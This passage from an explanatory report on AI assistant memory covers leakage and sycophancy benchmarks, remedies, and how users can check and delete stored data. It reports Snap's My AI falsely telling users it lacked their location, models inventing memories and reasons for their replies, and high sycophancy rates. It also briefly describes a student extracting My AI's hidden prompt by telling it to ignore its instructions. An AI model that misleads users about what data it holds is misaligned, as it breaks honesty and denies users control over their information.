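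A separate model graded the replies. For leakage and sycophancy, the researchers generated three replies to each request and counted the case as a failure if any of them was bad. Among 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 98% for sycophancy. The median model failed to fully use a relevant memory in 16.5% of cases.

| Model | Leakage in one reply | Leakage in any of three | Sycophancy in any of three | Useful memory missed |
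|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o's leakage was low partly because it often failed to use memory at all, since it also missed more than half of the useful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 had fairly low leakage and made the best use of relevant memories, so limiting leakage and using memory well don't always conflict.

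These rates are much higher than users should expect in everyday use, because the researchers searched automatically for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. When they replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, leakage fell to between 2% and 20%. The grader was also too strict. A human who checked 52 replies about leakage disagreed with about a third of the failures it reported. Its ranking of the models is more reliable, as it closely matched the preferences of six human raters.

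The test may be too easy because its cases have only 10 memories on average, whereas a long-term user may have hundreds. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5's violations rose steadily as the researchers added more inappropriate facts to memory.

PersistBench shows that memories often affect replies when they shouldn't, but it doesn't give a separate rate for replies that mention an inference, such as Maya's possible pregnancy. The leakage and sycophancy it measures are different problems. A reply that needlessly repeats a stored fact, for example, counts as leakage even if the model inferred nothing.

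### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to be careful. In *CIMemories*, cautious instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also made it leave out more of the necessary facts. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance from instructions that distinguish directly relevant memories from irrelevant ones and warn against treating a user's beliefs as facts. Most of the improvement was in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while three other models remained highly sycophantic.

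Warnings also had uneven effects on disclosure of the combined secrets in MemJoin. A privacy instruction reduced disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% with one memory system, but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with another. A second model that checked each finished answer removed nearly all the disclosures. However, the researchers gave this checker information about what each task permitted, which a real product would have to determine without their help.

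Other remedies change what the model reads. The software can load only the memories that are similar in meaning to the request, or have another model choose them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method on seven models. They kept all the memories but grouped them under headings such as Health, Finance and Schedule. In the most successful version, a model could add headings, such as Family.

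| Remedy | Change in leakage | Change in useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|
| Load only very similar memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 0% | 20% to 97% |
| Another model chooses (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 31% | 19% to 27% |
| Load only fairly similar memories (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% to 24.4% | 23.3% to 71.3% |
| Group under fixed headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | Down 5.7 points | 23.3% to 24.4% |
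| Group under flexible headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | Down 8.8 points | 23.3% to 20.7% |

Filtering by similarity removes most of the leakage, but mainly because it removes most of the memories. It may drop a vital note that has little in common with the wording of a request. Flexible headings are the only remedy in the table that improved both measures, and they reduced leakage in every model tested, but the improvement is modest. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the largest reductions, and its failure rate fell from 69% to 55%. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling from 96.5% to about 95%.

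Headings work best when each memory clearly belongs to one subject. Maya's folic acid question would go under Health, but a model could still connect it to a restaurant request, because food safety in pregnancy concerns both health and dining.

### Small rates over many replies

A low error rate can still affect most users if they use the assistant often. Suppose that each reply has a 2% chance of an unwanted use of memory, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that 50 replies in a row are all fine is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one unwanted use is therefore about 64%. The general formula is:

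1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has a 2% chance of an unwanted use, the chance of at least one passes 50% after 35 replies. To keep that risk below 5% over 50 replies, a provider would have to reduce the chance per reply to about 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, but the experiments allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked in 6.5% of single replies in PersistBench. The formula therefore predicts at least one leak in three replies 18.3% of the time, and the measured figure was 18.0%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the formula predicts 71%, but the measured figure was 59.5%, probably because Gemini failed repeatedly on some requests and hardly ever on others.

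The same average rate can therefore affect many users or only a few. In a group of 1,000 people who each receive 50 replies, a 2% rate produces about 1,000 unwanted uses. If everyone faces the same risk, about 640 people experience at least one. But the risk might fall entirely on 100 people, perhaps those with health notes in the assistant's memory about them. At a rate of 20% per reply, each of them would experience about ten unwanted uses. An auditor should ask a provider for the share of users affected over a month as well as the rate per reply.

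### Four other replies to Maya

The raw fish warning revealed what the assistant had inferred about Maya but not where the inference came from. The assistant could have handled the note about folic acid in at least four other ways.

| Approach | What Maya reads | If she is pregnant | If she isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | "The Lantern has noodles and sushi, and it's open until four." | She gets no warning | Nothing is lost |
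| Use it silently | "Try the hot noodles at the Lantern. It's open until four." | She may choose a cooked dish, without knowing why the assistant suggested it | The assistant steers her away from sushi for no reason |
| State the reason | "You asked about folic acid in March. If you're pregnant, you may want to skip the raw fish." | She gets a warning and can see its source | The guess may be awkward or painful, but she can correct it |
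| Give a general note | "The Lantern serves raw fish, which pregnant women are often told to avoid." | She gets a warning | She reads one unnecessary sentence |

Using saved information without mentioning it is the most discreet option, and people often want this for minor preferences. An assistant doesn't need to explain that it chose metric units because of a saved note. But when an inference is wrong, a user who hasn't been told about it has no reason to correct it. Just as Gemini may miss a divorce, an assistant may have no record that Maya's pregnancy ended between March and May, and it could silently steer her away from certain foods for months.

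Stating the reason lets her correct the mistake, but in correcting it she reveals something about her health, which the assistant may then store. The statement could also hurt her if she has had a miscarriage.

The general note avoids most of these problems because it needs only the restaurant's menu. However, it protects her privacy only if the assistant gives it to everyone who asks about such a restaurant. If the assistant shows it only to users who once asked about folic acid, it still reveals what the assistant inferred about them, though more tactfully. Giving it to everyone also has a drawback, because people soon stop reading warnings that rarely apply to them.

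Leaving the memory out is harder to defend when the danger is greater. If Maya had told the assistant that she had a severe fish allergy, it should choose a different restaurant and tell her why, so that she can check that it understood. One set of instructions that Pulipaka and colleagues tested generally bars using memories about one subject in requests about another, but lets dietary restrictions affect meal planning. By default, Claude would not save the allergy, so a cautious assistant without that memory should ask about allergies before recommending a place to eat.

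The folic acid question is much weaker evidence than a stated allergy. Maya may not be pregnant, and if she is, she has probably already heard the advice about raw fish. The assistant should therefore leave the question out of its restaurant recommendation and, if it warns about raw fish at all, use the general note.

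## Answering a user who asks what the assistant knows

Maya could ask her assistant why it picked a restaurant in Dublin, but she couldn't rely on the answer. A model produces statements about the data it has in the same way as any other text, and they can be false even when the data are in its context window.

### My AI and the nearest McDonald's

Snap released My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, to paying Snapchat subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone else that April. *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) described screenshots in which My AI told a user that it didn't know their location, then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. The tweet with the screenshots had more than a million views, and the two journalists got similar results themselves.

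David An, a student at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, got My AI to print its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them and then asking for the first few lines. According to this output, My AI received the user's city and local time, along with an instruction not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". Yet whenever An asked whether it knew where he was, it replied, "I do not have access to your location information," and offered to help if he shared his location.

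Kahn and Robison concluded that Snap seemed to have instructed My AI to deny having the user's location. The instruction they quote only limits when My AI may mention the location, and a direct question surely makes it relevant. If An's copy is accurate, My AI should have answered truthfully, so the denial probably had another cause as well.

It is also unclear how My AI found the nearest McDonald's. A city name might be enough to find it in a small town, but not in Chicago. My AI may have received a more precise location from another part of Snapchat, or a separate service may have done the search.

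Snap replied that My AI could give location-based answers if the user had let Snapchat use their location, and that the experimental chatbot sometimes made mistakes. Days later, The Washington Times (2023) reported Snap's further explanation that My AI could use any location the user had already shared with Snapchat, for example through its map feature, to recommend restaurants and other places to go. If the user stopped sharing, My AI would eventually lose access, but Snap didn't say how long this took. Until then, a user who had just turned off sharing would have had good reason to believe My AI if it falsely denied having access to their location.

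Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected to calling the denial a lie because lying requires intent and chatbots have none. She still thought it "very reasonable" to expect a chatbot to describe its privacy settings accurately. Snap's description of My AI did mention city-level location, and Aitken advised users to read such statements instead of relying on the chatbot. But someone who has just received a clear answer has little reason to check it. The UK's data protection regulator later investigated My AI.

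### ChatGPT on its own memory

ChatGPT has also given poor answers about itself. In May 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI introduced the chat-history summary, Willison asked ChatGPT how to opt out of it, and ChatGPT couldn't tell him. The model was receiving the summary but apparently had no information about the setting that controlled it. Willison eventually found that he could turn the feature off in the settings or archive any conversation he didn't want it to use.

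ChatGPT's explanation of the Half Moon Bay sign in a user's dog picture was only partly convincing. It said that he had mentioned the town earlier and that the sign matched the gravel, plants and mural in his photo. Gravel and plants don't identify a particular town, so the model may have made up the second reason when he asked.

A rule about relevance can make such questions harder to answer. The 2023 prompt for custom instructions, as reproduced by Willison, required ChatGPT to grade each request from "directly related" to the user's profile down to "not related". "What do you know about me?" is directly related, so ChatGPT should answer from the profile. "Why did you suggest that?" is harder to classify because it doesn't mention the profile, but the profile may be the reason for the suggestion.

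### How a false answer arises

Several different faults can lead an assistant to tell a user, wrongly, that it has no access to their location.

An assistant's statement that it doesn't know the user's location can be true of the context window but false of the product. The location may be available only through a tool that the model hasn't called yet. If the user then asks for the nearest pharmacy, the model calls the tool and receives an address a second later. To the user, this looks just like the My AI screenshots.

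A search service can also use a location without showing it to the model. For example, the model sends the query "restaurants open now", and the service adds the user's area and returns restaurants in Dublin. The model doesn't receive the location, but it could infer one from the results.

In other cases, the model has the user's location, but its instructions discourage mentioning it. A model can misread "don't mention this" as "deny this", especially if it is also told to give very short answers, as My AI was.

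Training is another possible cause. Developers train models on example conversations, and early chatbots usually had no access to a user's location. A model that has learned a standard denial from such examples may repeat it even when the user's city is in its context window. This would explain why My AI's denial went further than the instruction An found, but nobody outside Snap and OpenAI has been able to test this explanation.

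When a user asks a model why it gave an earlier reply, it has no memory of the calculations that produced it, so it reads the conversation and writes a plausible explanation. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and a product could keep this as evidence, but the reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the reply.

The model may also have lost the information. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that become too long for the model to process. The user may not know which parts the model can still read. The model may then deny having been told something that is still on the user's screen.

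### Finding the cause and fixing it

A developer or auditor who can read the context window and the tool logs can tell these faults apart.

| Cause | What to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Location comes from a tool | Whether the log shows a tool call just before the local answer | Tell the model to mention the tool when a user asks |
| Search service adds the location | Whether the results are local although the model's query names no place | Return the location used along with the results |
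| Instruction discourages mention | Whether denials become rarer without the instruction | Apply the instruction only when the user hasn't asked |
| Stock denial from training | Whether denials continue without the instruction | Train on examples both with and without a location |
| Invented reason | Whether the result stays the same without the supposed cause | Record which notes the software loaded |
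| No knowledge of the product | Whether the model can describe a new setting | Let the model search the help pages |
| Outdated permission | Whether a location still arrives after the user stops sharing | Check the setting at every request |
| Shortened conversation | Whether the earlier message is still in the window | Have the model explain that it can't read the whole conversation |

Willison proposed that providers make up for an assistant's missing product knowledge by detecting questions about the assistant itself and directing them to a search of the user manual. He added that providers would have to write a better manual first.

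Anthropic instructs Claude to search for further tools before denying that it has access, which addresses the first cause in the table. This wouldn't help a model that denies having the user's location even when it is already in the context window.

Separating the effects of an instruction and of training takes repeated tests, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an auditor asks "Do you know where I am?" 100 times in each of four configurations and counts the denials. These results are invented:

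| | City in the window | No city in the window |
|---|---|---|
| With "don't mention the location" | 70 denials, all false | 100 denials, all true |
| Without it | 20 denials, all false | 97 denials, all true |

Removing the instruction prevents 50 of the 70 false denials. The other 20 occur without it, so training is their most likely cause. The right-hand column shows tests with no city in the window. These are needed because a model that always claimed to know the user's location would get a perfect score on the other tests. Without the instruction, the model names a city three times when it has none, and a poor fix could make such guesses more common.

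The same method can test whether an assistant invented a reason for its output. To check ChatGPT's explanation of the sign, someone could request the dog picture 50 times with the memory of Half Moon Bay and 50 times without it. If the sign appears only when the memory is present, the gravel had little effect. Most users can't control the context window this precisely, so their tests are cruder.

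### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the full text of system and developer messages is private by default. The model may usually tell users its identity, abilities, available tools and knowledge cutoff. It shouldn't repeat the hidden messages or paraphrase them so closely that someone could reconstruct them. If it's unclear whether something is private, the model should lean towards keeping it confidential.

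These rules are unclear about users' own data. If a service puts "Approximate location: Dublin" in a system message, that line is both part of a hidden message and a fact about the user. OpenAI's examples of facts the model can usually share don't include data about the user, so a cautious model could keep Maya's city secret from her.

Two of OpenAI's other examples suggest a better reading. In one, a developer has told the model never to use the word "delve" but hasn't marked this as confidential. If a user asks whether the model is allowed to use the word, it should admit that it isn't. In the other, a system message contains the same ban, and the user asks whether the model's instructions include the word. The model should decline to answer, since "yes" would reveal the message and "no" would be a lie.

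The examples differ partly in who wrote the ban and partly in the question. One question is about what the model can do, and the other is about the contents of a hidden text. "Do you know where I am?" is more like the first.

The 2025 rules do permit lying in one rare situation. If a message explicitly marks information as confidential, and even a refusal would give it away, the model should answer as if it didn't know. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information.

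OpenAI expects this to matter mainly when someone is trying to trick the model. But if a developer writes, "The user is in Dublin. This is strictly confidential," the ranking could lead the model to give the same denial that My AI gave. Developers should never label a user's own data confidential.

OpenAI has since updated the Spec, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The version of 29 October, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

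The October version also has a new section on memory and other context. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (in German) that the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. It should give full and accurate answers when asked how it used context, and it must not claim that something is stored, deleted or forgotten unless it knows that this is true. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

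If Maya asked why the assistant had warned her about raw fish, under these rules it could answer, "I have a note that you asked about folic acid in March. You haven't told me that you're pregnant, but I may have guessed it from that." It should say "may" because the model can read the note but can't observe its own earlier calculation. If Maya then asked it to forget the note, it should confirm the deletion only after the memory software had reported success.

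The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec still lets the model use context without mentioning it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice as using such information "silently or naturally" where possible. This is compatible with honesty if the model gives a full answer when asked, but users may not realise there is anything to ask about. Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

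The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and Cornelißen quotes its warning that current models "do not yet fully reflect" it. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, has a similar warning. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour differs from its intentions, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. An auditor should therefore use both documents as standards for testing a product, not as evidence of what it does.

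### Declining to reveal a prompt and denying that data exist

There are good reasons to keep some instructions secret. Kahn and Robison point out that hidden prompts often contain safety rules, which are easier to get around if people can read them. OpenAI notes that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information may itself contain some of that information. It compares the model to a customer service agent who answers questions using a training manual but doesn't hand the manual to customers.

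Even short answers can reveal a secret if someone asks enough questions. Each truthful "yes" or "no" can halve the number of possibilities, so 14 answers can identify one word out of 16,384 (2¹⁴). This is why OpenAI's rules sometimes bar the model from confirming or denying that an instruction exists.

Aitken argued that companies should be open about their prompts, and Anthropic and xAI have since published many of theirs. A company may have good reasons to keep a prompt secret, but those reasons seldom apply to the user's own data. Telling Maya that the assistant has her city doesn't help her get around a safety rule or reveal anything about the rest of the prompt.

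Suppose an assistant's hidden prompt contains Maya's city and some confidential rules about refunds. She asks whether it knows where she is.

| Reply | Is it honest? | What Maya learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, roughly. I have Dublin as your approximate location." | Yes | What the assistant has, but nothing about the refund rules |
| "I can't discuss that." | Yes, but unhelpful | Nothing definite |
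| "Tell me your city and I can help." | Misleading | She will probably conclude that it has no location |
| "I don't have access to your location." | No | Something false |

The refusal also gives away the answer if the assistant refuses only when it has a location and otherwise says "no". The third reply contains no false statement, but it misleads her by implication. My AI misled An in much the same way when it invited him to share his location.

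One exception is when the person asking may not be the account's owner, such as someone who has borrowed a phone. Telling a borrower the current city is harmless, because they are in the same place as the phone. But a service could reasonably ask for a password or fingerprint before showing a home address, past locations or a note about folic acid. An assistant connected to email may also hold facts about other people, and the user may not be entitled to all of them.

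Designers can prevent much of the confusion by keeping user data apart from confidential instructions and labelling both, as OpenAI encourages developers to do. For Maya's assistant, the relevant part of the prompt might read:

```
USER DATA (may be shared with this user)
Approximate location: Dublin
Source: internet address, may be wrong
Don't bring this up unless it helps with the request.
If the user asks whether you have it, say what you have and where it came from.
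```

CONFIDENTIAL
Refund rules: ...
```

The last two lines of the first block keep the useful part of Snap's rule, which prevents irrelevant remarks about the user's location, and they tell the model what to do when the user asks a direct question.

### Three answers to "Do you know where I am?"

The right answer depends on what the model has when the user asks.

| Configuration | Suggested answer |
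|---|---|
| No location | "No, I haven't received a location for you in this chat. The company that runs this service may still be able to estimate one from your internet connection." |
| Approximate location in the context window | "Roughly. I have Dublin as your approximate location, based on your internet address. It could be wrong, for example if you're using a VPN." |
| Location available through a tool | "Not at the moment. This app lets me look up your location, but I haven't done that in this chat. Would you like me to?" |

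If a user asks whether the assistant knows where they are and the context window contains no location, a plain "no" would be accurate about the window but might lead the user to believe that the company has no location either. The assistant can't read the company's records, so it can say only that the company may have one. A plain "no" would also be misleading if the window contained a time zone such as Europe/Dublin. A better answer would be "Not exactly, but your time zone suggests that you're in Ireland."

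When the model has a user's approximate location, it should say where the location came from only if its context window includes the source. Otherwise it should say that it doesn't know how the app got the location. Before reassuring the user that it doesn't have their address, the model should check the saved memories and the rest of the conversation, where the user may have mentioned it.

If the assistant has a location tool, it should answer Maya's question before using it. She asked what the assistant already knows, and a lookup could collect her street-level location just to answer a yes-or-no question. But if she asks for a restaurant near her, the assistant can't answer without a location. OpenAI advised in 2025 that when a request clearly requires a step, the assistant should tell the user what it will do but needn't wait for approval. Once it has looked up her location, it has to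 answer the original question differently: "Yes. I looked it up to find you a restaurant, and you appear to be in central Dublin."

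## Checking what is held and removing it

An assistant's answer about its own data is weak evidence, so a user who wants to know what a service holds has to compare several kinds of evidence. The checks below are for people inspecting their own accounts. An auditor can also run them on a test account filled with invented facts, such as a false hobby mentioned once in a long chat. Because the auditor knows every fact in the account, they can easily notice when the memory page leaves one out.

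| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings and memory pages | What the service lists as remembered | That nothing else is stored |
| Ask the assistant in several wordings | Facts and guesses the model can produce about the user | Which of them are stored |
| Open the sources under a reply | A chat, file or email linked to the reply | Everything that affected the reply |
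| Repeat the question in an unpersonalised temporary chat | Whether personalisation probably changed the answer | What the service has stored |
| Change one input at a time | Which input a local answer depends on | That the model doesn't receive the others |
| Read the published system prompt | Standing instructions to the model | The user's own data, or unpublished instructions |
| Export the data | Which chats are still in the account | That the company has no other records |

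### The memory page and the assistant's own list

ChatGPT's memory controls are in its settings, under Personalization, then Memory. Some accounts have a memory summary there and others have a list of saved memories. Claude lists its notes by topic in its memory settings. Gemini keeps past chats on one page and the notes users have asked it to save on another, so a user has to check both.

The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* advises users to check whether the memory summary is accurate, as well as whether memory is on. A wrong assumption that ChatGPT made in the background is harder to notice than a wrong fact. Even if the summary looks fine, ChatGPT may remember more, since OpenAI says the summary may omit details.

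The next step is to ask the assistant a broad question, such as "What do you remember about me?", and then narrower ones about health, work or family. Forward Future's *Your chatbot has a file on you* suggests asking "What have you figured out about me that I never told you directly?" It describes a test of ChatGPT and Gemini that produced guesses about an income level, based on a German car and a nanny contract, and a chronic foot problem, based on a year of questions about toe pain.

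Such answers are hard to interpret because the user has asked the model to guess. The model may have worked out the income on the spot, in which case there is no stored note to delete. A model can also invent memories, as Johann Rehberger found when he had ChatGPT list what it remembered about him. But some false entries may be in the stored notes. In the study by Dash and colleagues, about 9% of the notes ChatGPT had saved had little or no support in the user's messages.

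The user can check an item by asking which conversation it came from and then looking for that conversation. The user can also repeat the original question in several new chats. An item that returns each time in nearly the same words is probably in the text the model receives, while one that appears only once is more likely to be a guess.

Asking in a regular chat adds each answer to the history that ChatGPT can remember. Temporary chats avoid this. According to OpenAI, a temporary chat set to "Personalized" can use existing memories but doesn't create or update any. Users must choose this setting before sending the first message, and saving the chat afterwards turns it into a regular one.

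### Sources and unpersonalised chats

If ChatGPT lists sources below a reply, the user can open the past chat, saved memory, file or email behind each one. The list can be incomplete, and it doesn't appear in conversations shared by link, so an auditor collecting examples from other people should ask for screenshots.

Gemini's labels can be wrong as well as missing. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that Gemini may incorrectly display the label "Your saved info". Google's *Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used, and advises users to ask if it doesn't. Claude cites the past chats it refers to.

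A better way to test whether memory affected an answer is to ask the same question without it. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" doesn't use memory, custom instructions or plugins, so if the answer changes, any of the three could be responsible. Answers also vary by chance, so comparing one pair of replies isn't enough.

Google offers a similar option, "Try without personalization", which regenerates a Gemini reply. Users can also turn off Personal Intelligence partway through a chat, but Gemini can still use the earlier part of that chat, so starting a new chat is a cleaner test. Anthropic's description of Claude's incognito chats covers what Claude saves from them but not what it reads, so pausing memory and turning off chat search is a safer way to test Claude.

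Willison had to repeat a photo-location experiment in 2025 because ChatGPT could already tell his town from old chats, which shows why such a control matters. Even an unpersonalised chat might have spoiled the test, because ChatGPT can estimate a user's city from their IP address.

### Changing one input at a time

A location test should use a new unpersonalised chat each time, so that a town named in one reply can't affect the next. Maya might ask for a café nearby, change one setting, and ask again. These results are invented:

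| Device location | Network | Device time zone | Cafés in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Home, in Dublin | Dublin | Central Dublin |
| Off | VPN in Toronto | Dublin | Toronto |
| Off | Home, in Dublin | Tokyo | Central Dublin |
| On | Home, in Dublin | Dublin | Within 200 metres of her home |

With device location off, the assistant suggested cafés in another city only when she used the VPN, so it was probably using her internet address. Changing the time zone didn't affect the suggestions, but the model may still receive it. She can test that by asking what time it is. She should test device location last, because that reply will name places close to her home.

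If the second test had still returned cafés in Dublin, it wouldn't have shown that the service ignores internet addresses. Gemini, for example, might have used a saved home address or a location from Google Maps. Google also names Android Auto, its software for cars, as a possible source, so someone testing Gemini should check all three settings first.

### Published prompts and exported data

A company's published system prompt contains the standing instructions it is willing to show users. Anthropic publishes current and past prompts for its Claude apps, but not for Claude Cowork or its programming tool, Claude Code. Willison keeps a copy that makes the versions easy to compare. When a prompt changes, an auditor should repeat the earlier tests.

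The published text still has gaps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, but Claude could describe detailed rules for using it. According to Claude, the core prompt was followed by separate blocks for whichever features were on, including notes on the memory system and tools for searching past chats.

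This is the model's own account, so it isn't proof, but it fits Willison's earlier finding that Anthropic's published prompt omitted the descriptions of Claude's tools. If the account is right, the published prompt lacks the instructions that someone auditing memory would most want to read.

An export gives users files they can search themselves. ChatGPT users can request one under "Data controls" in the settings. It can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The download includes a browser-based viewer that lets users search all their conversations for a word. A separate file lists the chats for which the user has created a shared link, according to OpenAI's *Data Export*.

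Users can also search the conversation files for the phrase "model set context updated", a method used by Dash and colleagues. The phrase marks where ChatGPT's older memory tool saved, changed or deleted a note. The researchers had to reconstruct the notes this way, which suggests the exports they studied had no separate list of them.

OpenAI says an export contains chat history and "other relevant account data". It's unclear whether that includes the current memory summary, so a user who finds no summary in the files can't conclude that ChatGPT doesn't have one. Anthropic says that Claude's exports include all memory data. In Europe, a legal request for access may produce more data than either company's export tool.

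### Not mentioning, turning off and deleting

A user who wants an assistant to forget something will find several controls that sound alike but do different things.

| Aim | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using memory but keep the chats | Turn off Memory | Turn off Memory, or Personal Intelligence for one chat | Pause memory and turn off chat search |
| Remove one fact | Delete the memory and every chat, file or app source that contains it | Delete any saved note and every chat that contains it, and disconnect any app that does | Delete or edit the topic, then delete the chats |
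| Clear all memories | "Delete and turn off memory" for the summary; older saved memories separately | Delete all activity and saved notes | "Reset memory" |
| Effect of deleting only the chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Gemini stops personalising answers from that chat | Memory notes from the chat remain |

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" isn't in the table because it doesn't remove anything from the original source. It suits a harmless annoyance, such as Willison's town turning up in a picture of his dog, but it is a poor choice for someone worried about what OpenAI has stored.

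Turning off ChatGPT's memory also leaves past chats in place, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. Some accounts have a separate "Reference chat history" setting. When a user turns that off, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats themselves. Claude, by contrast, won't later add conversations that took place while its memory was paused.

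In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the memory summary. Since August 2026, memory notes have been separate from conversations, so a user who deletes a chat must also check the topic list for notes from it.

Gemini can find the same fact in a chat and in a connected app, so a user who only deletes the chat or only disconnects their email account may leave the fact where Gemini can still find it. Even after a user deletes an email or photo, Gemini's answers may not change for several days. Google has not offered these Personal Intelligence connections in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, so this part of the problem wouldn't yet affect Maya in Dublin.

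Deleting a chat can leave copies elsewhere that are easy to overlook. Files saved to ChatGPT's Library or Space remain after the user deletes the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google warns that deleting a shared Gemini chat doesn't delete its public link. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation only moves it out of the main list, and any connected-app data in it also stays, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

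The companies keep data for different lengths of time:

| Data | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Users can delete them at any time |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Removal begins at once, but chats that reviewers have read stay for up to three years | Up to 30 days on back-end systems |
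| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | Not in the chat history; at least 30 days on business plans |

OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it must keep for security or legal reasons and chats it has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The 30-day figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which has separate terms for people who let the company train on their chats.

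Permission for training is a separate setting in ChatGPT too, and turning it off doesn't delete anything. If a user testing their own account presses thumbs down on an intrusive reply, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

### Safety uses that continue with memory off

ChatGPT can still use earlier conversations for limited safety purposes even when a user turns off memory or chooses an unpersonalised temporary chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may extend the method to biological and computer security risks.

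The summaries exist because a request can look harmless until the model reads it alongside an earlier conversation. Someone who talked about suicide on Monday might ask an ordinary-sounding question about medication on Wednesday. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

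The summaries can contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave them an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't say how long, and it doesn't describe a page where users can read or correct them. An unpersonalised chat is therefore a good control for a question about restaurants, but a weaker one for someone whose earlier chats included a crisis.

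### Removing Maya's folic acid question

Suppose Maya uses ChatGPT and wants it to forget the question she asked in March. She should test its behaviour before deleting anything, so that she can compare the answers before and after the deletion.

1. **Measure.** She asks "What should I order at a sushi restaurant?" in ten personalised temporary chats and ten unpersonalised ones, and counts the warnings about raw fish. The question doesn't mention folic acid or pregnancy, so it can't give the model the fact she is testing for.
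2. **Find the copies.** She reads the memory summary, opens any sources under the restaurant reply from May, and requests an export. She searches the export for "folic", "vitamin" and "pregnan", which finds both "pregnant" and "pregnancy".
3. **Delete the chats.** The search finds the March question, the May restaurant reply, and a chat in which she asked why the assistant had warned her. She deletes all three, because ChatGPT could rebuild the memory from the assistant's own guess. She also checks her archived chats and looks in Library for any files, such as a photo of the vitamin label.
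4. **Delete the memory.** She removes the item from the summary and any separate saved memory. Doing this after deleting the chats gives the background process less chance to write the note again. If she has connected an email account that contains a receipt for the tablets, she deletes the receipt or disconnects the account.
5. **Wait and repeat.** OpenAI says that deletions and memory updates take time to spread through its systems. She runs the first test again the next day and once more after 30 days.

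She could instead tell ChatGPT to forget the folic acid question, but in a regular chat that request would create another conversation about folic acid, which she would also have to delete.

Her invented results might look like this:

| | Warnings before deletion | Warnings after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 7 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Unpersonalised | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

The model also gives this warning once in ten replies without any memory of her, so the one remaining warning doesn't mean the deletion failed. If the rate were still 70%, the chance of getting at most one warning in ten replies would be about one in 7,000. But if she had started with only two warnings in ten, a drop to one would be weak evidence that the deletion had worked, because at an unchanged rate of 20% she would get one or none about 38% of the time.

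The test shows that the question has probably stopped affecting this kind of answer. To check whether the chats are gone from her account, she can request a second export and search it for the same words. Neither test can show whether OpenAI still has a copy in its logs or backups. The first export is still on her computer and contains the folic acid question, so she should delete that file too.

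## Applying European data-protection and consent rules

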